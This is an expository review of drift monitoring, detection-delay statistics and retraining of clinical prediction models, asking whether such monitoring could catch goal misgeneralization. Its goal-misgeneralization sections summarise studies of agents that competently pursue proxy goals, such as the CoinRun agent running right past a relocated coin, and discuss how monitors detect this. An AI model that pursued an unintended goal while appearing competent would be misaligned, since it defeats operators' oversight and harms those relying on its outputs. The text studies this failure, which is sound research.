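# Drift monitoring and scheduled retraining as a safeguard against goal misgeneralization

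## What is the safeguard, and what would it have to catch?

Drift monitoring means checking a deployed prediction model for signs that conditions have changed since its training data was collected. Hospitals and lenders do this because a model that estimates the risk of death or default can lose accuracy even when its code hasn't changed. When that happens, they adjust the model's outputs or retrain it on newer data. In goal misgeneralization, an AI system stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. Researchers have studied this failure mostly in agents, which are systems that take sequences of actions. A change in conditions brings out both problems, so the monitoring and retraining that hospitals and lenders already do is a natural candidate for a safeguard against goal misgeneralization too.

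Two emergency departments at UC San Diego Health run such a routine around COMPOSER, a neural network that estimates every hour whether a patient will develop sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, within the next four hours. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes a dashboard that compares the median of every input with upper and lower limits from the training data. The team also checks biweekly what share of sepsis cases the model catches and what share of its alerts are correct. If performance drops below preset thresholds, the team has a written plan to retrain the model. COMPOSER had not needed retraining by the time the paper was published, so the example doesn't show how well that step works.

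### What drifts, and what a refit changes

Let x be what a model receives about a case and y the outcome. Input drift is a change in P(x), the mix of cases. Concept drift is a change in P(y given x), as when patients tend to have different outcomes from earlier patients with the same recorded data. Some researchers use "drift" only for slow changes, but in the broad sense it includes sudden ones.

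*Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) describes a case of input drift caused by a medical center's own decision. Vanderbilt University Medical Center used a model to flag patients at risk of suicidal behavior. In the model's first year, clinicians had to screen about 19 flagged patients to find one true case. In February 2021 the center began applying the model to a much broader population, and the figure jumped to 136. Among the original kind of patient, it stayed near 22.

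Both kinds of drift can happen at once, as they did with EuroSCORE, a formula for the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) compares EuroSCORE's predictions with actual deaths across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. The average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. Because the formula was fixed, only a change in the patients could have raised the average, and they were getting older. Actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8% over the same period, so patients with a given set of characteristics must have become much less likely to die.

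By the end, EuroSCORE overstated the risk nearly threefold. This was a failure of calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. EuroSCORE's discrimination, which is how well a model ranks higher-risk cases above lower-risk ones, showed no systematic decline. Discrimination is usually measured by AUROC (the same as the c-statistic for yes-or-no outcomes), the probability that a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome scores higher than one who does not. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and EuroSCORE's AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85.

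A model's calibration can be poor without affecting its discrimination, as an invented example shows. A model scores three groups of 100 patients, of whom 5, 10 and 20 die. It gives the groups risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, which are in the right order but twice the real risks. Its AUROC is about 0.66, and halving every prediction would not change that, because AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions. But a hospital that reserves an aggressive treatment for patients above 15% would give it to the middle group, whose real risk is 10%. A dashboard that tracked only AUROC would not reveal the error. This pattern is probably not rare. In four hospital systems that nobody altered after deployment, *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) found that calibration often worsened before any detectable change in discrimination.

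Recalibration adjusts a model's output probabilities without refitting the model itself. A common version takes the log-odds of each prediction, logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), and replaces it with

a + b · logit(p).

The intercept a moves all predictions up or down, and the slope b spreads them out or pulls them together. *Validation of Risk Prediction Models to Inform Clinical Decisions* reports a typical result for two models used after acute kidney injury. Both ranked new patients well, with AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.86, but overstated the risks until the researchers adjusted the slope and intercept.

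Retraining refits the model or trains it further on newer data. Davis, Walsh and Matheny warn that refitting a risk score on a recent group of patients can overfit, and may do no better than recalibration. But recalibration does almost nothing to correct a wrong goal. As long as b is positive, it cannot change the order of the scores, so a system that always takes its top-scoring option would take the same option afterward. Retraining is the only part of the routine that might correct a goal.

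Models may be updated on a schedule, when a monitor detects a problem, or with no fixed schedule or trigger. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (Jenkins, Martin and colleagues, 2021) contrasts QRISK, a cardiovascular risk score updated yearly, with EuroSCORE, whose successor arrived 13 years after the original. Some protocols combine scheduled and alarm-triggered updates. *Time-split validation and cross-platform transferability of an explainable MALDI-TOF MS machine-learning model* sets out one for a tool that screens *Klebsiella* bacteria for antibiotic resistance. It calls for retraining every six months, and immediately if any of four performance measures misses its target. The new version goes live only if it ranks recent samples at least as well as the old one. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends more caution, treating retraining as an option only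 after someone has found the cause of a shift.

### A competent agent with the wrong goal

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play it by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by reward. The coin was at the far right end of all 100,000 generated training levels. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, getting past the obstacles as competently as before.

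In training, "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward, so the reward could not favor either goal. "Go right" was a proxy goal, one that matches the intended goal in training but can diverge from it later. A level with the coin somewhere in the middle is a distinguishing case, because pursuing the proxy there leads to a different result from pursuing the intended goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) defines the dangerous kind of shift as one in which the share of distinguishing cases rises from α in training to a larger β in deployment. Goal misgeneralization is a particular risk when α is close to zero, and a particular concern when β is close to one.

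The word "goal" describes behavior here. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) point out in *Goal Misgeneralization* that using it does not imply that the agent represents a goal internally, let alone that it wants something. The description can still be tested. Langosco and colleagues tested whether their agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level by giving it a wall it could pass through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right.

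An agent that becomes incompetent looks quite different from one that competently pursues the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues show both failures in a single agent, which had learned to visit colored spheres in the correct order by following an expert partner. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it skillfully followed that partner around the obstacles and was penalized repeatedly, although it could observe the penalties. It scored far worse than an agent moving at random. A stuck agent tends to score around zero, and anyone watching can see that it has broken.

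Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as occurring when an agent gets low reward in a new environment and its path is more probable if it is pursuing some goal than if it is following an unoptimized rule. In a small grid world, they calculated the probability that an agent's path was goal-directed. It was 0.07 for the broken agent and 0.9999 for both the agent with the right goal and the agent with the wrong goal. A measure of competence can therefore separate working agents from broken ones, but it doesn't show which goal a working agent is pursuing. To determine that, an operator needs the reward or some other record of whether the intended result came about.

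### How long the repair takes, and what harm comes first

Such records often arrive late. Jenkins and colleagues use the term "data-action latency" for the time between a change in the data and the reaction to it. For the safeguard it helps to split that interval into four parts:

response time = label lag + detection delay + decision + repair.

Label lag is the time between a prediction and the outcome that shows whether it was right. Detection delay is the further time a monitor needs to distinguish a real shift from noise and raise an alarm. Someone then has to decide what to do. Repair means collecting enough new cases, refitting the model, checking the result and deploying it.

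Label lag can outweigh the other factors. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) models a mental-health classifier that handles 300 cases a day. An alarm sounds when the classifier's precision (the share of its positive predictions that are correct) falls more than 5% from the baseline. When labels arrived a week late, the alarm sounded several simulation steps late, with each step representing about 1.7 days. When labels arrived months to years late, the alarm did not sound before the simulation ended.

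A monitor that tracks only the inputs needs no labels, so label lag doesn't delay detection, but it may miss a drop in performance. In the same simulation, precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70 while no input monitor gave a reliable signal. Retraining on a fixed schedule doesn't depend on an alarm, but it adds its own delay. If retraining happens every six months, a shift that occurs at a random time is followed by the next retraining three months later on average. Retraining also needs labeled cases from after the shift, so label lag still delays the repair.

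Harm before repair is roughly the rate of wrong actions multiplied by the response time. Suppose a shift causes 6 wrong actions a day. If labels take 30 days, detection 14, the decision 7 and the repair 14, the response time is 65 days and the system takes 390 wrong actions. Cutting detection to 7 days would prevent 42 of them.

The multiplication assumes that errors occur at a steady rate and are similar in size. That is tolerable for a risk score that a clinician reads before acting, but it can mislead badly for an agent. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026), a study of agents built on language models, calls a change irreversible if no operation available to the agent at recovery time can restore the earlier state. One such change on the first day could outweigh all 390 errors.

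For the safeguard to protect against a wrong goal, three conditions have to hold:

- The monitor must see the shift.
- Retraining must correct the goal.
- Both must happen before serious harm.

Each can fail while the others hold. If the operators of a CoinRun agent logged only whether the character survived and finished the level, the log would show no failures after the coin moved. If they noticed the problem but gathered new training levels in which the coin still nearly always lay at the right-hand end, the reward would again favor "go right" almost as much as "get the coin", and retraining might change very little. Operators who did both things properly could still act too late.

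### The case in favor, and the missing test

The best case for the safeguard is that a proxy goal does no damage until conditions change and it diverges from the intended goal. Drift monitors are designed to detect such changes. The data collected afterward should also contain cases that distinguish the two goals, which the original training data lacked. An operator who monitors for drift and retrains on the new data should therefore get both a warning and the examples needed to correct the goal.

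The CoinRun experiments give this some support. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, agents became far more likely to go for the coin, and more randomization helped further. After a real shift, the share of distinguishing cases could be much higher than 2%. But those agents saw the randomized levels during their original training, whereas retraining starts from an agent that has already learned to run to the right. Shah and colleagues recommend monitoring deployed models to detect goal misgeneralization, ideally before it becomes catastrophic. They add that developers would still have to work out how to change or retrain the model.

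Nobody appears to have tested drift monitoring and scheduled retraining together against goal misgeneralization. A further search in early December 2026 found no experiment in which a drift monitor raised an alarm over a wrong goal and retraining then removed it. The evidence on timing comes from clinical and credit models, while the evidence on goals comes mostly from game-playing agents, so conclusions about the combination have to be inferred.

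Each of the closest studies leaves out part of the problem. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) combined monitoring with updating in a simulated deployment on the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Updates triggered by drift improved the model's performance during the COVID-19 pandemic. But that model estimates the chance that a patient will die within two weeks. It takes no actions and has no goal to misgeneralize in the way the CoinRun agent did. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is relevant to retraining. It examines how successive stages of training shape the goal an agent ends up pursuing, using agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each tested in over 250 unfamiliar environments. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework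 for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* comes closest on monitoring, since its method looks for the step at which an agent departs from its task. But the method repairs only that run, and the agent starts the next one with whatever goal it had learned.

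## How quickly can a monitor detect a shift at best?

Any monitor needs a certain number of cases to distinguish a real shift from chance variation. Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection. Their results give a lower limit on detection delay, so it's possible to estimate how fast a monitor could be before looking at how fast hospitals and lenders detect shifts in practice.

Detection speed is limited because faster detection brings more false alarms. A hospital that investigates every bad week will catch real shifts early, but most of its investigations will find nothing. If it waits for a bad year before investigating, it will rarely raise a false alarm but will usually detect real shifts late.

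### Adding up the evidence

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a procedure called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. It keeps a running score, and each new case moves the score up or down depending on whether that case is more probable after the shift or before it:

Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + ln[P₁(zₙ) / P₀(zₙ)]), starting from S₀ = 0.

Here zₙ is what the monitor records about the nth case, P₀ is the distribution of those records before the shift, and P₁ is their distribution afterward. The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold h. The score can't fall below zero, so even after a long run of normal cases, bad cases never have to raise it by more than h to trigger an alarm.

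A hospital could use a CUSUM to check whether the death rate among a model's patients has risen from 10% to 12%. Each death adds ln(0.12/0.10), or about 0.18, to the score, and each survival subtracts about 0.02. At a death rate of 10% the score keeps falling back to zero, and above roughly 11% it tends to climb. The hospital would need a second CUSUM to detect a fall in the death rate, like the one that made EuroSCORE overstate risk. To monitor calibration, it could replace the fixed 10% with each patient's predicted risk and the 12% with a correspondingly higher risk.

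### The lower limit

The limit depends on two quantities. The first, γ, is the average interval between false alarms: the number of cases that pass, on average, before an alarm when nothing has changed. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old distributions,

D = Σ P₁(z) · ln[P₁(z) / P₀(z)],

where the sum runs over everything the monitor might record. D is the average amount that one case from after the shift adds to the evidence. It is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

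In 1971 Gary Lorden proved that as false alarms become very rare, the least achievable delay approaches

ln(γ) / D.

The delay here is the expected delay under the worst-case timing of the shift and the worst-case history before it. Lorden also showed that CUSUM attains this limit (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, *Beyond boundaries*, 2024). CUSUM is in fact exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion for any γ (*Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models*, 2023).

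For the rise from 10% to 12%, D is 0.12 · ln(0.12/0.10) + 0.88 · ln(0.88/0.90), or about 0.0021. If the hospital tolerates one false alarm per 10,000 cases, ln(γ) is 9.2. Detection then takes about 4,400 labeled cases, or 44 days at 100 cases a day. For a rise to 20%, D is about 0.044, and detection takes about 210 cases, or two days.

Lorden's formula is a good approximation only when γ · D is large, and for the rise to 12% it is just 21. In that range the formula is much too pessimistic. A finer approximation treats the score as a continuous random walk with a floor at zero:

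γ ≈ (eʰ − h − 1) / D

delay ≈ (h − 1 + e⁻ʰ) / D.

With γ at 10,000, the first equation gives a threshold h of about 3.2, and the second gives a delay of about 1,100 cases.

| Death rate rises from 10% to | D | Delay by Lorden's formula | Delay by the finer approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.0021 | 4,400 cases (44 days) | 1,100 cases (11 days) |
| 15% | 0.012 | 750 cases (8 days) | 320 cases (3 days) |
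| 20% | 0.044 | 210 cases (2 days) | 115 cases (1 day) |

On either calculation, small shifts take disproportionately long to detect, because D is roughly proportional to the square of the change in the rate.

Allowing fewer false alarms delays detection, but the delay grows much more slowly than the time between false alarms. At 100 cases a day, one false alarm per 10,000 cases means one every 100 days. If the hospital would accept only one every ten years, detecting the rise to 12% would take about 27 days instead of 11.

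The best alarm threshold depends on what an alarm triggers. *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* (2025) proves that no fixed threshold gives the best model performance in all conditions. Its method compares candidate models after each drift signal and adjusts the threshold over time. In one example, it cut alarms from 36 to 3, and the model's mean accuracy rose from 49% to 58%. So a more sensitive monitor isn't necessarily better, even if the extra alarms are acceptable.

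Label lag adds to all these delays. If the outcome is death within 30 days, the hospital has to wait until day 30 to confirm that a patient survived. The alarm for the rise to 12% then comes about 41 days after the shift, and the alarm for the rise to 20% comes about 31 days after. For a large shift, label lag is nearly the whole delay, and a better detector would save a day at most.

Detection also takes longer when cases arrive more slowly. A hospital with 10 cases a day instead of 100 would need about 108 days to collect the same 1,100 cases. Davis and colleagues warn that small organizations may be unable to tell drift from noise, and suggest they might pool their monitoring through the networks hospitals use to exchange patient records.

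### When nobody knows what the shift will look like

CUSUM must be given P₁ in advance, but the size of the next shift is usually unknown. A CUSUM designed for a rise to 12% would be slow to detect a rise to 10.5%, because its score wouldn't tend to climb. Adaptive windowing (ADWIN), published by Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà in 2007, doesn't need P₁ because it compares recent data with slightly older data.

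ADWIN tracks a single number, according to *Concept Drift Detector Examples*, part of the documentation for the Menelaus software library. This could be 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. ADWIN keeps a window of recent values and tries many ways of splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance would plausibly explain, it signals drift and discards the older part. The required difference shrinks roughly in proportion to √(1/n₀ + 1/n₁), where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of values in the two parts. ADWIN can therefore detect a large jump from fewer new values than a slight one.

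The window grows while conditions are stable and shrinks after a shift, leaving recent cases that can be used for retraining. The same documentation describes another detector, which has a warning level below its alarm level, and recommends retraining on the cases that arrive between the warning and the alarm.

A dynamic calibration curve lets ADWIN monitor calibration, which is a property of many predictions and can't be measured from whether one patient dies. The curve estimates the observed event rate at each level of predicted risk, and each new outcome adjusts it slightly through a step of stochastic gradient descent. For each patient, the monitor measures the gap between the model's prediction and the curve's current estimate at that level of risk, and ADWIN checks whether the gaps are widening. The curve adds some delay because each outcome moves it only a little. Larger steps would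 make it follow a shift faster but would also make it more sensitive to noise.

A fixed-size window is simpler. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes models that predict whether COVID-19 patients will survive for 28 days after admission. A monitor checked calibration in a window of 2,000 patients that moved forward 500 at a time, and triggered an update when miscalibration passed a threshold. The updated models always outperformed the original ones during New York City's successive waves. But a fixed-size window dilutes a sudden shift. After the first 500 patients from the new conditions, three quarters of the window still comes from the old ones, so a change in the average shows up at only a quarter of its real size.

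### Many inputs and small groups

A clinical model may have dozens of inputs, and a team that monitors each one separately multiplies its false alarms. With 50 independent inputs and each monitor set to one false alarm per 10,000 cases, the team will get a false alarm about every 200 cases. To get back to one per 10,000 overall, the team would have to set each monitor to one per 500,000. The delay in detecting a shift in one input with the same divergence as the rise from 10% to 12% would then increase from about 1,100 cases to about 2,800.

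Combining the inputs into one score should do better, because together they can carry more evidence than any one of them. In practice, a monitor can fail to use much of that evidence. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) studied how soon a monitor can tell that a language model has begun to hallucinate, or produce false or unsupported text. The monitor received 33 measurements for each token (a word or part of a word). From the divergence between faithful and hallucinated text, Itkin calculated a lower limit on the detection delay of about 1.3 tokens at one false alarm per 100 tokens.

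The fastest detector took 11.5 tokens on average to catch a hallucination, but it caught only about a quarter of them. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay lasting until the end of the text, the detectors averaged between 56 and 66 tokens. A CUSUM that treated the 33 measurements as independent and normally distributed took about 41 tokens even with misses excluded. Adding measurements made that CUSUM slower, because each one added error from the wrong assumption.

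Most of the gap came from the detector's score, which captured less than a quarter of the evidence in the measurements. Itkin also tried measuring how consistent the model's answers were when it generated them several times. These measurements added information, but the retrained detector was no faster. The theoretical limit is therefore a poor forecast of how quickly a monitor with many inputs will detect a shift, though it remains useful for ruling out speeds that no monitor could reach.

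Subgroups pose the opposite problem, since an average over all patients can hide a shift in a few. Suppose the death rate rises from 10% to 12% only in a group that makes up a tenth of patients. The overall rate then rises to 10.2%. A CUSUM designed for that change, with the usual γ of 10,000, would raise an alarm after about 6,700 cases on average. It would raise one after 10,000 cases on average even with no shift, so an alarm would be weak evidence of a shift. A separate CUSUM for the group would need about 1,100 of its members, or 108 days at 10 a day. *Emerging algorithmic bias*, a study of models for surgical patients, reports that current practice is to monitor and update one common model for the whole patient population.

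### With and without outcomes

Many monitors avoid label lag by not using outcomes. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) formally defines the main types of monitor. A label-based monitor raises an alarm when a performance measure, such as AUROC, falls more than a set amount below its value on the validation data. An input monitor raises one when the distance between the old and new P(x) exceeds a threshold. Lenders often measure this distance with the population stability index. A third type applies the same test to the model's outputs, such as its average confidence or how often it predicts each class.

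Only label-based monitors measure performance directly, but they can miss errors and give ambiguous results. Davis and colleagues followed several models at Vanderbilt, including one that predicts readmission to hospital within 30 days. They tracked the ratio of observed to expected readmissions, but the records could omit readmissions to other hospitals. The ratio may have begun to fall in the last year of monitoring. That could have meant that the model was becoming miscalibrated or that the hospital was getting better at preventing readmissions, and the researchers couldn't tell which from the ratio alone. A ratio for all patients can also be close to 1 while the model is wrong in the range of risk where doctors make decisions.

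Input monitors fail in two ways. They raise alarms over harmless changes, as when a hospital starts using a model on younger patients for whom the relationship between symptoms and disease is the same. They also miss pure concept drift. Guan and colleagues give the example of a new clinical guideline that changes the correct label for patients with the same recorded features. P(x) stays the same, and so does the distribution of the model's outputs, because the outputs depend only on the inputs. D is therefore zero for any monitor that uses only the model's inputs and outputs, and the lower limit on the delay is infinite whatever statistical method the monitor uses.

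Most real shifts are mixtures, so an input monitor may still give a useful hint, but *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the correlation between input-drift measures and actual loss of performance as weak. The paper proposes reproducing an observed shift in test data and estimating its effect on the model. It notes that existing methods of this kind usually assume a single cause, such as a new population or a fault in the data, and can misjudge performance when both occur together.

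Some recent work tries to make label-free monitors ignore harmless change. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) train a classifier whose last layer can generate many slightly different versions of its predictions. Before deployment, they repeatedly sample cases from the original conditions and record how often the most divergent version disagrees with the main prediction. After deployment, they repeat the measurement on new, unlabeled cases. The monitor raises an alarm if disagreement is higher than in nearly all of the original samples. They expect the versions to diverge mainly on cases where the training data left the answer uncertain.

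In tests that included predicting deaths among hospital patients, the method raised few false alarms under harmless shifts and detected harmful ones about as well as its competitors. Its mathematical guarantees hold only under assumptions about how the data and the correct labels change. For example, if a new treatment saved half of the patients who would previously have died, and the patients' recorded data were otherwise the same, the versions would disagree exactly as much as before.

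Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, take another approach. They use a second model to predict missing labels and a few real labels to correct for the bias in its predictions. At each time step, their monitor received one labeled case and 15 unlabeled ones. They tested it on an image classifier by gradually adding noise to the pictures, and the error rate passed the tolerated limit at step 600. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and one that used only the real labels did so at about step 800. A monitor with no labels raised no alarm before the test ended.

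Zhang and colleagues also monitored a question-answering language model and switched to harder questions at step 200. The error rate passed the limit at step 280, and the mixed monitor raised an alarm at about step 500. Part of that delay comes from measuring the average error rate since deployment. If a shift is sudden and constant, the time this average takes to cross the limit is proportional to how long the model had been working well. If the same shift had come after 2,000 good steps instead of 200, the average would have taken 800 steps to cross the limit instead of 80. CUSUM avoids this because its score can't fall below zero.

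Better guesses at the missing labels sped up detection only modestly. The alarm came at step 509 on average with the weakest of five labeling models and at step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1, which was still 250 steps and 250 real labels after the questions changed.

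## How soon do hospitals notice that a model has degraded?

Hospitals seldom publish when anyone first noticed that a model was getting worse. Most studies use old records to work out when the decline began. They show when a monitor could have raised an alarm, which may be long before anyone noticed. The clearest exception comes from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when nurses at the University of Michigan reported that a sepsis model was producing too many alerts.

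### The sepsis alerts of spring 2020

The Epic Sepsis Model is a widely used commercial model that warns hospital staff of possible sepsis. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted its alerts between November 2019 and April 2020. They aligned the hospitals' records so that day 0 is the start of the week of the first COVID-19 case.

| Week beginning | Patients in the 24 hospitals | Alerts per day | Share of patients triggering an alert |
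|---|---|---|---|
| Day −21 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Day 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| Day 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Day 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Day 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Day 28 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |

The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalization. By then the share of patients triggering an alert had more than doubled across the 24 hospitals. The nurses must have noticed somewhat sooner, but Wong and colleagues don't report when the first complaint was made.

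A simple count of alerts might have been faster. In the nine weeks ending with the week of the first case, the share averaged 9.1% and never rose above 9.6%. In the week beginning on day 7 it was 10.6%, more than three standard deviations above that average. A control chart, which raises an alarm when a measurement leaves its usual range, could have raised one by about day 14. This estimate was made in hindsight from the pooled figures, and one hospital's weekly count would be noisier.

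These numbers don't show that the model had degraded, because Wong and colleagues did not measure its accuracy. Hospitals had canceled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average and more of them may have deserved an alert. Even at a constant 953 alerts a day, the fall in patients from 10,159 to 6,634 would have raised the share from 9% to 14%, but the number of alerts also rose by 43%. The nurses were reacting to a heavier workload, which would have been the same if every alert had been correct.

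### What staff at the bedside can miss

Clinicians also noticed excess alarms just after patients were admitted at the University Hospital of Bern, where a model called BEACON warns intensive care staff of circulatory and respiratory failure. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, checked this against a log of the model's predictions for 212 admissions and found that 16.5% of alarms came within an hour of admission. These early alarms were about as common in patients who stayed stable as in those who later deteriorated, so the hospital stopped sending them to physicians.

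The same log showed that BEACON's risk estimate fell as a patient's latest laboratory results aged from under 2 hours to over 22, even in patients who went on to deteriorate within eight hours. Clinicians could not see this fault at the bedside, because an alarm is also absent when a patient doesn't need one. Hospitals had this problem with simpler alert rules too. *Agile Acceptance Test–Driven Development of Clinical Decision Support Advisories* describes defects in such rules as surprisingly common and warns that alerts that fire too rarely can go undetected for long periods.

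Other errors are spread too thinly for one person to notice. In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022) trained models on patients who entered intensive care at a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2010, then tested them on later patients. The sepsis model declined most, with its AUROC falling by 0.090 by 2017–2019. In a hypothetical group of 100 consecutive patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis, the outdated model would miss one more of the 11 than it had originally. A physician who sees a few of those patients would probably never connect the extra miss with the model.

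Guo and colleagues also tested training methods meant to make a model robust to shifts before they happen, which would make it less urgent to notice degradation. Overall, these methods did no better than ordinary training on the same years of data.

Errors in individual predictions can become easier to notice when a hospital adds them up. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* examines a model that predicts which emergency patients will need a hospital bed. The researchers trained it on data from 2016 and 2017 and ran it unchanged on records from 2018 to 2023. Its AUROC was slightly higher in the later years (0.875 against 0.860), but its average daily error in the number of beds needed rose from 0.04 to 7.4, mostly between 2020 and 2022. A manager who planned beds from the forecast would have had a good chance of noticing the growing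 error, but checking AUROC alone would not have revealed it.

### Four systems that nobody changed

The most detailed evidence on slow decline comes from Kopanitsa, who followed four systems at one large healthcare organization for 18 to 24 months after deployment. Nobody changed the models, their inputs or their alert thresholds during that time. Each group of three values in the table covers validation before deployment, the first six months of use, and the period after that.

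| System and what it predicts | Label lag | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: transfer to intensive care within 24 hours | 24–72 hours | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 3–14 days | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| C: a diagnosis in specialty clinics | 2–8 weeks | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| D: an adverse outcome within 30 days, from scans | 7–30 days | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

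The calibration slope is b in the recalibration formula, the factor that would make the model's log-odds match real outcomes. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. If System A gives one patient ten times the odds of another, the real ratio is about 7.6 at a slope of 0.88 and about 5.1 at 0.71. During its first six months, System A still ranked patients almost as well as before.

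Kopanitsa repeated the comparison using only the first three months after deployment. Across the four systems, the calibration slope fell by 0.08 on average, more than chance would readily explain. AUROC fell by 0.01 on average, which could have been chance. A team that checked calibration might therefore have found the problem within about three months, plus the label lag. In Systems A and B, a team that relied on AUROC would probably have needed more than six months.

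System D is an exception. Its AUROC fell by 0.03 in the first six months, while the change in its calibration slope was within the margin of error. Monitoring calibration alone could have delayed detection of the decline.

For System A, the wait for outcomes explains very little of the delay in noticing the decline. Outcomes arrived within three days, and the system made 1.24 million predictions over the study. The delay depended more on how gradually the decline developed and whether anyone was checking calibration. For System C, the wait for outcomes was substantial. If diagnoses took eight weeks to confirm, a team would not have complete results for the first three months until about the end of the fifth month.

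Some warning signs didn't depend on outcomes. Kopanitsa measured how often inputs were missing when a model made a prediction and how late they arrived. In System A, an increase of one standard deviation in missing inputs went with a fall of 0.42 standard deviations in the calibration slope. For a change in patient demographics, the corresponding fall was 0.05 and could have been zero. In all four systems, missing inputs were more closely associated with declining calibration than demographic changes were. Missing inputs tended to increase before or as calibration worsened. A hospital can also record them immediately, before treatment prompted by the model's warnings changes the outcomes.

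The likely reason is that a model can receive less information about each patient even when the patient population is much the same. In Systems A and B, the gaps were mostly in recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and notes that staff had not yet entered. These inputs can show that a patient is getting worse today, unlike age and sex, whose distribution across a hospital usually changes slowly. If a model treats old or incomplete data as equally informative, its predictions become too extreme, which is what a slope below 1 indicates. BEACON's response to aging laboratory results shows the same weakness in individual patients.

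This is one author's study of one organization, and outsiders can't check what changed on the wards because the systems are anonymous. It found only associations, and two measurements that both drift over two years will be correlated even if neither affects the other. Kopanitsa's pooled analysis allows for a trend over time, which helps, but monthly data provide only about 20 points per system. The study also excluded systems that someone had retrained or adjusted, which are the cases where staff were most likely to have noticed a problem. It doesn't report when staff became aware of the decline in the other four.

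### What regular performance checks would find

The US Veterans Health Administration uses a score to estimate which of more than 5 million patients will be hospitalized or die within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) recalculated the score for each December from 2016 to 2020 and compared it with hospitalizations and deaths by the following March. The score's AUROC stayed stable, but among the tenth of patients with the highest scores, the share who were hospitalized or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. The researchers estimate that this drop amounted to 18,288 more false positives.

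The last outcomes were available in March 2021. The researchers began their analysis 22 months later, in January 2023, and published it in August 2025. The study does not show whether staff had already noticed the problem.

An alarm would also have been easy to misread. The score is a percentile, so the top tenth always contains a tenth of the patients, however many fall ill. Over the same period, the share of all patients who were hospitalized or died fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. The top tenth contained about 48% of those patients in both the first and the last year. Nearly all of the extra false positives therefore came from the drop in hospitalizations and deaths rather than from worse ranking. An alarm would have correctly flagged the rise in false positives, but retraining the model to rank patients better might have done little to reduce them.

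Kolla and colleagues found no significant drift in the scores from 2016 to 2018 and link the later decline to the pandemic. Their yearly figures make the timing less clear, because about two thirds of the decline appeared between the scores of December 2018 and those of December 2019. The outcomes for the December 2019 scores came from a period that ended in March 2020, when the pandemic was only beginning to affect US hospitals. The study used one score per patient per year, which is too infrequent to date the shift more precisely.

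More frequent checks don't always find degradation. Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool*, tracked a model's monthly results on control charts for a year at an Amsterdam hospital. The model predicts whether a blood culture will be positive, and it ran in the background, where physicians couldn't see its predictions. COVID-19 patients made up 10.8% of the cases even though the training data contained none, and the share of patients admitted to the hospital fell outside its usual range. The model's AUROC and other performance measures still stayed within their limits.

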